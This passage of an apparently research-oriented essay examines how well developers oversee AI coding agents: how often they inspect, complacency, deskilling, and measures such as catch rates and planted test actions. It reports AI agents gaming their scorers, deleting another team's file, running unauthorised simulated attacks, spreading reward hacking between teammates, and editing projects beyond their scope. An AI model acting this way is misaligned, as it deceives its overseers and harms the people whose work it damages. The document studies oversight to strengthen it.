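The rule counts only the harm that an inspection prevents on the spot. But an inspection also adds to the record, which helps with later decisions. Once the developer stops inspecting at 94 clean actions, her record stays at 94. She can't count the next thousand actions as clean just because she heard of no trouble, unless any damage would have been obvious.

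Suppose the agent then gets worse, and 2% of its actions are harmful. If she were still inspecting every action and catching 80% of the harmful ones, she would find one after about 63 actions on average. If she inspected one action in twenty at random, it would take about 1,250 actions, and about 25 of those would be harmful. If she inspected nothing, she would find out only when she noticed the damage.

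Random inspection takes an average of only one and a half seconds per action in this example, and it keeps the record up to date. Twenty-five mistakes would be tolerable if each took an hour to fix but disastrous if each took a hundred hours, so occasional sampling can't replace checking every action where a mistake would be severe.

### New models and new settings

The formula for *p* also assumes that the agent's rate of harm stays the same. When a vendor replaces the model behind an agent, the old record describes a system the developer no longer uses, even if the product's name and interface haven't changed.

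AI models differ widely in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. The security company Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of such cheating. The test covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

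Knowing who made a model is not enough to justify checking it less either, because models from the same developer can cheat at different rates. Within Google's Gemini 4 family, Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Hydrogen in 18.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The uncertainty is considerable, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, but Opus 5's rate is well above that range.

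A developer can't use these figures to predict how often her own agent will do harm, because Gray Swan chose the scenarios to measure cheating and her work may offer fewer opportunities for it. The company also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself. The tracker does show that switching models can change the rate of bad behaviour many times over, which a developer couldn't learn from a few weeks with one model.

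A new model can behave better or worse than earlier ones. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it in simulated cybersecurity exercises with the safeguards that block such activity switched off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Someone who trusted GPT-6 Astra because of a good record with either earlier model would have been too trusting, at least for this kind of work.

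After a switch, a few careful checks are enough to expose a very bad model. A model that cheats in 62.8% of runs has less than a 1% chance of getting through five runs without cheating. Moderate differences take much longer to detect, since a model that cheats in 4.1% of runs would still produce 50 clean runs about one time in eight. A record long enough to justify checking severe actions less may also be out of date before it is complete. At 100 inspected actions a day, inspecting 9,600 would take more than three months, and Gray Swan's reports on three different Gemini 4 models are all dated between 10 and 18 November.

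The same model can behave differently in a new setting. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents, some of which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated after seeing a cheat accepted. Even when later given a different problem and an empty shared record, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had previously seen an empty record. A developer who has watched one agent work well on its own for months therefore has little evidence about how a team of them will behave.

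### Complacency in the cockpit

Experiments on complacency (monitoring a system too little because it seems reliable) suggest that an overseer's attention can also decline without a deliberate decision to check less.

The classic experiment is in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. For some participants, the routine's detection rate stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

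After about 20 minutes, the people with constant automation were catching substantially fewer of its failures than the people with variable automation. Twenty minutes is too short for anyone's skill to fade. A second experiment also showed that people were able to do the task, because they detected failures very well when monitoring was their only job, whether the automation was constant or not. They missed failures only when other work competed for their attention, as it does for a developer who answers messages or runs a second agent while the first one works.

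Some of this decline could be sensible. When a person has other things to do, she has to neglect them to look at the monitor, which raises *c* in the checking rule and lowers the right amount of inspection. A low catch rate therefore doesn't prove complacency, which means looking less than the risks and the competing work justify. But some people with constant automation had a routine that was consistently poor, so a good record can't explain why they would stop watching.

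The most worrying possibility is that a long run of good work lowers *s* as well as *p*. The agent would fail less often, but the person overseeing it would also become less likely to notice when it did. Under the rule, people would then inspect less partly because their inspections had become worse. An obviously erratic agent may hold people's attention better than one that fails once in a thousand actions.

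More experience doesn't seem to solve this. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found that complacency appears mainly when people have several tasks at once. Lee and See cite a 1996 study by Riley in which pilots, who are used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did.

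But a trusting attitude is not necessarily the cause. Lee and See also describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used automation whose reliability stayed constant. People who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency caught 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. If so, teaching developers to distrust agents in general may achieve less than giving them fewer things to do at once.

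All these experiments used simple monitoring tasks, where anyone who looks can see a failure. A developer who looks at an agent's command may still not understand it, so she has to contend with poor comprehension as well as divided attention.

### How practitioners describe their own trust

Salerno and colleagues based their survey on recurring themes in their interviews, and both show that familiarity and trust affect permission decisions in ordinary work. Among the 107 respondents who answered the permission questions, 57.0% said they were more likely to grant a request if they trusted the tool or its vendor, and 31.8% said they paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably several times. Several successes are a very short record by the standard of the checking rule, although they may be enough for trivial actions. The 57.0% includes people whose trust came from the vendor's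 reputation, since the question combined reputation with experience. A reputation may contain useful information from other users, but it seldom distinguishes between kinds of action or between one model and the next.

Otherwise the answers fit the rule well. People were more willing to grant requests where the possible loss was small: 98.1% for read-only access, 82.2% for work in a controlled or isolated environment, and 81.3% when the limits of the access were clear. Good behaviour would not persuade everyone to allow severe actions: 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data, 56.1% would never grant root access, which gives full control of a computer, and 23.4% would never allow deletion. 70.1% said they supervised important or risky work more closely.

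If people behaved like this, their trust would be specific in the way Lee and See recommend. But these are self-reports by volunteers who were recruited through professional contacts and online forums and may be unusually interested in permissions. Many of the settings files Anthropic examined allowed any Python program to run, which suggests less careful behavior.

The interviews also suggest how specific trust turns into general trust. One practitioner was quite concerned about permissions at first, but noticed that the agent kept "asking for similar permissions" and eventually "stopped caring". However, one request can be far more dangerous than another that looks similar. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed other projects too. Earlier good work inside one project would not have shown that this could happen.

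Not everyone becomes less careful with time. One interviewee became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents, a reasonable way to learn about failures too rare to meet in one's own work. Another said that trusting a tool "doesn't mean it does what it claims to", and wondered which files it had opened.

People also approve requests for reasons unrelated to trust. One practitioner with three hours to deliver a piece of work described generating the code, testing that it ran, and shipping it without reading any of it. Another often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish. A tool's record of approvals doesn't show which ones the user considered carefully, so Salerno and colleagues advise vendors not to treat repeated clicks on "allow" as evidence that the user wants that decision automated.

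## Whether skill improves or decays while agents do the work

A developer who checks her agent's actions closely, instead of clicking "allow", still has to be able to recognise its mistakes. Experience with the agent could strengthen that ability by showing her more of its mistakes, or weaken it because the agent now does the work that once taught her to recognise them.

### Knowing the agent and knowing the subject

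Familiarity with an agent mainly helps people decide when and where to look for mistakes, while knowledge of the subject helps them judge what they find. Suppose the agent on the invoice task writes a download page that finds an invoice by its number but never checks that it belongs to the customer who is logged in. Anyone could then read other customers' invoices by changing the number in the web address. A developer who has used the agent for a year may look for this problem because she remembers the agent leaving out such checks before. A developer who knows web security could notice the missing check on her first day with the agent.

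Some of the lessons Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees had learned were only about how the agent behaves. One had noticed that the agent starts doing things nobody asked for after half an hour or an hour of continuous work. Another had found that correcting it mid-task rarely gets it back on track, so it is better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Both lessons help users interrupt the agent effectively, and neither requires understanding the code.

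When the interviewees didn't know the subject, however, they tended to defer to the agent. One said of unfamiliar software libraries, "I usually will have to trust the model." Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." This person could reject only code that looked wrong to a beginner. A third gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the answer more if they agreed, which helps only if the two don't make the same mistakes.

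The measurements so far favour subject knowledge. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, people rated as experts in the task recovered from trouble far more often than novices. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested understanding more directly in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They gave 54 computer science students a quiz on web programming and then had them build a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some students, chosen at random, used an agent that edited their code. The rest used a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards everyone answered 12 questions about their own code.

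Students who did well on the first quiz understood their code better, whichever tool they used. But among those who used the agent, the quiz score didn't predict how well the game worked. Novices handed in code as accurate as the experts' but understood less of it, so a teacher or manager who looked only at the finished product couldn't have told which students could oversee the agent.

The students had been coding with AI for 16 months on average, but the analysis of comprehension didn't include that experience, so it can't show whether familiarity with AI tools helped too. Understanding code is also only a precondition for intervening well. Researchers would have to measure both kinds of knowledge in the same people, and count the faults each person stopped, to settle which matters more.

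### Close supervision by experienced developers

For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues studied developers with at least three years of professional experience. Between August and October 2025, they watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each on tasks the developers had chosen, then interviewed them. They also surveyed 99 others. The title refers to "vibe coding", which means trusting the AI instead of carefully reviewing its code.

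Most of the developers in the study controlled the agent's work closely. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Nine checked every change the agent made. The paper describes all nine as working within their own field, although it is inconsistent about one of them. Three others, all on unfamiliar tasks, let the agent lead and didn't necessarily review its code. Instead, they tested the results and watched the agent's decisions. Two of them, for example, refused to let it install additional software.

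People most need protection from their own ignorance when the work is unfamiliar, yet that is when these three seem to have read the least code. Thirteen people are too few to establish a pattern, but this behavior matches what Dhanorkar and colleagues heard. Of the 99 developers surveyed, 65 also said that their subject expertise was critical to using agents well. The survey invited people active in AI projects on GitHub, and only 6% replied, so the respondents may be unusually committed to using agents well.

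The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues were less reassuring. When reviewing finished work, interviewees often assumed the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the output for anything odd. Busy reviewers need some of these shortcuts to save time. But the plan is misleading if the agent departed from it, and passing tests prove little if the agent wrote them to match its own misunderstanding.

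Some of the difference between the studies may come from their methods. When a researcher is watching on a video call, a developer has good reason to read every change, whereas an interviewee describes an ordinary week from memory.

Neither study measured how many errors people caught. Huang and colleagues saw developers reviewing code, but their methods didn't include planting faults or looking for ones the developers had missed. The closest thing to a result is one developer's remark about moving a project to a new framework in three days: "I don't think we've caught a single bug." That could mean the code had no bugs or that nobody noticed them. Both studies are good evidence that experienced people try to supervise agents, but they don't show how well the supervision works.

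### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" gives a reason to expect that even conscientious supervisors will get worse. Engineers automate the parts of a job that a machine can do reliably, and leave a human operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill and an up-to-date understanding of what the machine is doing. People maintain both by doing the work, which the operator no longer does. The failures also tend to be unusual, because the machine handles the usual cases, so they demand more skill than the routine work did. A more reliable machine makes the problem worse, because the operator steps in less often and gets less practice.

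Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned the job by hand, but that their successors can't be expected to have that skill. By her argument, experienced people would lose ability and newcomers would never acquire it.

Programming with AI removes only some of the practice that keeps skills from decaying. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers rated 26 activities and experiences for work with and without AI. With AI, they reported reading less documentation, having less control over the design and stepping through code less with a debugger, a tool that runs a program line by line. They also reported losing track more often of what their code was supposed to do. But they reported finding and fixing bugs, and solving hard problems on their own, about as much as without AI.

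These programmers still had bugs to fix, but they traced through the code to find the cause less often. Perhaps the AI now does more of the diagnosis. If so, the programmers are losing practice at the part of debugging that an overseer most needs, even though debugging still feels familiar. The ratings only record perceptions, though, so they can't show how much diagnosis they actually do.

### Learning a programming library with AI

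*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the best-known test of whether newcomers acquire the skill. According to Anthropic's account of the trial, the participants were 52 mostly junior software engineers. All had programmed in Python at least weekly for more than a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. A randomly chosen group could use an AI assistant that could produce the correct code, and the rest worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

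The group with AI scored 50% on average and the group without it scored 67%, a statistically significant difference. The gap was widest on questions about debugging. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant. Anthropic suggests that the group without AI learned more about debugging because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own. This would be the mechanism Bainbridge described, occurring at the start of a career.

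The average conceals large differences in how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Left all the code to the AI | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then left all the code to the AI | 4 | 35% |
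| Relied on the AI to debug or check the code | 4 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. Participants chose their own approach, and those who asked about concepts may have been better or more curious programmers to begin with, so these averages don't establish that AI does no harm to people who ask good questions. Anthropic acknowledges that the patterns don't show cause and effect. The lowest score is still worrying for oversight, because the people who got it let the AI find the faults.

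In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software blogger Goedecke questioned treating the paper as proof that AI makes its users slower and dumber. The trial measured what people remembered minutes after first using a library, so it doesn't show that anyone lost an existing skill, and Anthropic concedes that it may not predict how skills develop over time. The assistant in the trial answered questions in a sidebar, whereas an agent that edits files and runs commands by itself might leave people with even less to do. The result is somewhat more credible because it runs against the commercial interest of Anthropic, which published it.

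Balepur and colleagues' experiment fills part of that gap, because some of the students used an agent. They finished the game faster and more accurately than the chatbot group but scored much lower on questions about their own code. All the students then had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot to help. The former agent users did slightly better, apparently because they started from better code, but they did worse once the researchers adjusted for its quality. Students who copied and pasted their prompts or automatically accepted edits tended to understand the least, although less capable students may have been more likely to work that way.

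The experiment is also a limited guide to professional work. It used GPT-4.1, an old model by now. The students took part for extra course credit and had no reason to care about the game afterwards, and nobody had told them they would be asked about the code. A developer who expects to maintain her code for years would presumably pay more attention.

The most relevant test for oversight is whether people can find a fault. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) describes an experiment in which novices built an enrolment page and then had to deal with a fault the researchers had planted. The researchers had removed an instruction to wait for the server's reply and the code that undid a failed enrolment, but the page still appeared to work under good conditions. Novices who had used AI without restrictions had seen the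 page work without needing to learn why, and they spent their time inspecting buttons and other visible parts instead of the code that fetched the data.

### Endoscopists after three months with AI

Doctors who search for growths in the bowel provide the most direct evidence on whether experienced people lose skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The AI marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 of these examinations, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. Once introduced, the AI was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

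The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. The plausible range for this drop of six percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5.

If the AI caused this, very experienced doctors became worse at detection within months, which is faster than most versions of Bainbridge's argument would suggest. But the study did not randomise exposure to AI, and it had no comparison group of centres that never introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that seasonal variation, a trend over time or a change in the patients could also explain the decline. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss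 of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, but the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal, offered an interpretation that resembles targeted oversight. They suggest that doctors who can rely on the AI to mark growths may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities that people need when the AI is absent or wrong. This is possible, but the study doesn't show any compensating gain in what doctors found without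 AI. In their published reply, Budzyń and two co-authors called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to determine whether the effect is genuine.

A later trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Their measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

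| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 past examinations | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Neither group's rate afterwards differed reliably from its rate before, so the doctors apparently hadn't learned anything lasting from the AI either. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that range, although the Norwegian figures are consistent with a smaller loss.

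Both studies could be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI by the last phase, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest the effect may fade once doctors stop using the AI. They also cite an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes travelled less far over the image when they had help from AI. A habit like that could carry over to the next day's unaided examinations and disappear after a few months without AI. A developer who uses agents every day is more like the Polish doctors, since she has to judge the agent's work in the same weeks she relies on it.

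The Norwegian result is also a weak test of whether experienced doctors become dependent on AI, because the AI didn't improve their detection. Pedersen and colleagues think some of them may have disliked using it, and doctors who didn't rely on it would lose little when it was removed. The trial was also limited because doctors estimated polyp sizes by eye, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection didn't decline, but they caution that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

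Agents could damage skill more than AI that assists endoscopists does, because a developer may hand over the whole job, while an endoscopist still steers the camera and examines every patient herself.

### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who delegates has fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider alternatives or doubt a conclusion, and loses track of the state of the work. They also describe a problem that Bainbridge's operators didn't face. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, a tired person's careless approvals train the agent to produce confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make careful review less likely.

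They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes many actions, all of which the user has to track. They add that people already report losing focus and that agents are changing too fast for anyone to adapt. Their paper is a position paper with no new measurements, and some of its support is indirect, such as early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI.

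The opposing view is that practice helps people learn where agents fail, and Anthropic interprets experienced users' higher interruption rate this way. Some developers do learn from practice. One interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had learned "as a hard lesson" never to leave a project entirely to the agent, after it made a technical decision and forgot it hours later.

However, people learn such lessons only from failures they notice, and they can overestimate their own ability. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Familiarity with an agent also becomes less useful when the vendor replaces the model, while knowledge of databases or web security does not.

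The same person can get better at one part of oversight and worse at another. To catch a fault, she has to look in the right place and then recognise what she sees. Suppose a new user looks at 30% of the faults and recognises 80% of those, so she catches 24%. After a year she knows the agent better and looks at 60%. If she now recognises only 50% of the faults she looks at, she catches 30%, which is more than before despite the lost skill. If she recognises only 30%, she catches 18%. In this example, she catches more faults than she did as a new user as long as she still recognises more than 40% of those she looks at.

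Several observations would help to decide between the two views:

| Observation | Favours Mitchell and colleagues | Favours the reply |
|---|---|---|
| People search for planted faults in an agent's work when they start using agents and again a year later | They catch fewer | They catch more |
| The faults are of a kind the agent hasn't made before | People catch fewer than they did at the start | People catch as many as before |
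| Some people regularly work without AI and others have stopped | Those who have stopped catch fewer | Both groups catch about the same share |
| Newcomers have only ever worked with agents | They stay behind people who learned by hand | They catch up as they get to know the agent |

The model and the difficulty of the faults would have to stay the same, because a better agent might leave only subtle mistakes to find, which could make its overseers look worse. None of the studies of developers described here made these comparisons over months. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why ordinary usage records can't replace such comparisons. The records cover a very large number of people but mostly show them using abilities they already have. Experiments can measure whether people are acquiring new abilities, but only on a small scale.

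## How to measure whether oversight has improved or weakened

A developer's oversight of her agent has improved if she would stop a larger share of its harmful actions now than she would have a year ago. Usage records don't contain that share, so most studies rely on what is easy to log: how often people approve actions, how often they interrupt and how long they take to answer. Each of these measures can change in the same way whether oversight is improving or getting worse.

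### Why the usual counts are ambiguous

Suppose that of 1,000 permission prompts, 970 are for safe actions and 30 are for harmful ones. A developer who judges every prompt correctly approves 970 of them, or 97%. Another developer who refuses 3% of prompts at random also approves 97%, but she stops only about one of the 30 harmful actions.

The interruption rate is no better, because it can rise simply when people switch to auto-approve.

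Response times are ambiguous too. Someone who answers in two seconds may be clicking without reading, or may recognise a test command she has run forty times, while a two-minute delay doesn't always reflect careful thought, since the reviewer may have left her desk. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking at how response time varies with the work. They see a warning sign if people spend less time on reviews while approving just as much, don't slow down when the agent's work gets more complex, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.

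These patterns are more useful than an average, but people can fake them. Mitchell and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people are judged by it. A developer who knows that her manager tracks response times can wait ten seconds before clicking. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that such tracking is workplace surveillance and employers could use the data to evaluate performance.

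### Five better measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Harmful actions stopped ÷ all harmful actions | Someone has to know which actions were harmful |
| False refusals | Safe actions refused by mistake ÷ all safe actions | People also refuse safe actions because they don't want them |
| Warranted interruptions | Interruptions of harmful or mistaken work ÷ all interruptions | Leaves out bad runs that nobody stopped |
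| Stopping delay | Time or number of actions from the first harmful action to the stop | Runs that nobody stopped have no delay |
| Harm that got through | Total damage ÷ amount of work done | Depends on the agent as well as the overseer |

The catch rate and the false refusal rate should be measured together, since a person who refuses everything catches every harmful action but gets no work done. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* had participants supervise a simulated day of agent work, and reports both the share of overreaching actions they blocked and the share of required actions that went through.

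The share of interruptions that were warranted can mislead without a count of the runs that needed stopping. Suppose a newcomer and a veteran each oversee a hundred runs, ten of which go wrong. The newcomer interrupts five runs, three of them for good reason, and the veteran interrupts nine, four of them for good reason. The veteran's share of warranted interruptions is lower (44% against 60%), but she stopped four of the ten bad runs and the newcomer stopped three. The time taken to stop bad runs can mislead in a similar way. Someone who stops one bad run in ten, always within five seconds, looks very quick if the calculation ignores the other nine.

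People ultimately care about the harm that oversight fails to stop, but this is hard to measure because serious harm is rare. Anthropic has used a model to grade Claude Code sessions on two scales from 0 to 10. One measures how severe the harm was, from a reversible change to a scratch file up to irreversible damage across a company. The other measures how explicitly the user asked for the action, which separates an agent's overreach from harm the user requested. But Anthropic graded only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, so the results leave out any harm those systems missed. For code review, Yu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers changes in their approval rate alongside the defects later found in the code.

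### Sensitivity and willingness to refuse

When a developer's catch rate falls, she may have become worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, or just less willing to refuse any command. Signal detection theory measures these two changes separately. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to people who monitor AI systems for signs that something is wrong, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-assisted work for errors.

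In the standard version of the theory, each command gives the developer an impression of how dangerous it is. The impressions from safe commands form a bell curve. Those from dangerous commands form another bell curve of the same width, centred further up the scale. Because the curves overlap, she can't separate the commands perfectly, so she sets a threshold and refuses any command that seems more dangerous than that. Her sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations:

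*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-refusal rate)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(17%) is −0.95 and *z*(3%) is −1.88. Her threshold, measured from the centre of the safe commands, is −*z*(false-refusal rate). A higher threshold means she is less willing to refuse.

The testers in Anthropic's August experiment refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic hasn't published how often they refused harmless ones. For illustration, suppose they refused 3%, which is the share of all permission prompts that Claude Code users refuse in ordinary work:

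| | Catch rate | False refusals | *d*′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.88 |
| Late, if false refusals stayed the same | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.88 |
| Late, if false refusals fell | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.58 |

If false refusals stayed at 3%, the testers lost most of their ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If false refusals fell to 0.5%, the testers could tell them apart as well as before but had become less willing to refuse. The published results are consistent with either case, or anything in between.

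Even the early *d*′ of 0.93 is poor, because a person who caught 68% of dangerous commands would also refuse 32% of safe ones. At 0.24, she would do little better than guessing.

Research on visual search makes a change in willingness to report plausible. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare, but their sensitivity didn't reliably change. However, those people were looking for objects in pictures, which is quite different from working out what a command does.

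Being less willing to refuse can be harmless or dangerous, depending on the action. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best threshold. If only the costs of mistakes count, a person should refuse when her impression of a command is more than β times as likely to come from a dangerous command as from a safe one, where

β = (number of safe commands ÷ number of dangerous commands) × (cost of a false refusal ÷ cost of a miss).

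Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and that refusing a safe command wastes two minutes. If approving a dangerous one wastes an hour, β is about 33, so the developer should refuse only on strong evidence. If it wastes a hundred hours, β is about 0.33, so she should refuse even if a command gives an impression that safe commands give nearly three times as often as dangerous ones. A developer who becomes less willing to refuse test runs but still readily refuses database deletions is targeting her oversight. If she also becomes less willing to refuse deletions, her oversight has weakened, even if her *d*′ is unchanged. Researchers should therefore calculate sensitivity and willingness to refuse separately for minor and severe actions.

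The formula for *d*′ depends on the assumption that both curves have the same width. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) tested this by instructing 31 airport screeners to reject bags more readily. The screeners' *d*′ fell, although the instruction should have changed only their willingness to reject bags. Another measure, which allows impressions of dangerous items to vary more than impressions of harmless ones, stayed constant. Sterchi and colleagues recommend always calculating this measure as well, assuming that the curve for harmless items is half as wide as the curve for dangerous ones. Under that assumption, a change in willingness alone could explain the lower catch rate in the example above only if false refusals fell to about 0.06%, rather than 0.5%. The ratio between the widths comes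 from X-ray images and may differ for agents' commands.

### Planted test actions

Real harmful actions are too rare, and often too hard to identify, for researchers to calculate a catch rate from them. Researchers can plant test actions instead, much as airports have long done with threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, airports do this to measure performance, to expose screeners to threats more often and to give them feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get.

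A planted action has to be harmless whatever the person answers, as it was in Anthropic's experiment. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes a further precaution at a European airport. When a screener reports a planted item, the system immediately reveals the test, and the screener has to inspect the same bag again without the planted item. A coding tool could likewise reveal the test and then show the developer the real prompt. It should also keep the planted command out of the agent's record of the conversation, because the agent might otherwise change course after seeing the developer refuse a command it never proposed.

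The tests also have to look real. *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found visible flaws in about one in six planted images, though the flaws had little effect on detection. A planted command should name files that exist in the project and appear at a point where the agent would plausibly run it.

Airports plant fake items in 1% to 4% of bags. If 1% of the commands a developer reviewed were planted, and she answered 100 prompts a day, she would see one test a day. If only one real command in 10,000 is dangerous, the tests would make dangerous commands seem about a hundred times as common as they are, which is likely to change how she behaves. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes laboratory experiments in which extra images, which participants knew about, raised the share containing a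 target from 4% to 44%. In the experiment with the more realistic images, people found more targets than under double reading but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell images with targets from those without was about the same. Planted commands might similarly make developers more willing to refuse without making them better at judging which commands are dangerous.

Caruso and colleagues found that people became even less willing to report rare targets when they got feedback after every decision, perhaps because most of the feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. A coding tool should therefore probably give feedback only on the planted actions.

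A company that plans to keep planting tests can largely ignore these effects, because people will continue to work under the conditions in which it measured them. A researcher who wants to know how people behave without tests should plant very few per person. She could also randomly assign people different test rates to see how much the rate affects behaviour.

Repeated tests can also exaggerate the effect of experience. In the airport study by Buser and colleagues, screeners caught a growing share of the planted items over four years, until most scored close to the maximum. They may have become more skilled or come to recognise the images, at least 10% of which the airport replaced each year. If researchers reused the same planted commands in tests of AI oversight, veterans would have seen more of them than newcomers and would look better for that reason alone.

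There is good evidence that people who score higher on planted tests are also better at catching real items. Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on planted images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. Screeners caught 79% of the covert items, a smaller share than they caught of the planted ones. Planted tests can therefore show who performs better and whether a group has changed, but they may overstate how many real threats people would stop.

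### How many planted actions are enough

To tell a catch rate of 17% from one of 5%, researchers need about 105 planted actions per group. This gives them an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula for comparing two proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂, whose average is *p̄*, is

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

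With 0.17 and 0.05, this comes to 1.52 ÷ 0.0144, or about 105 tests per group. Smaller changes take many more tests, with almost 800 per group needed to detect a fall from 17% to 12%.

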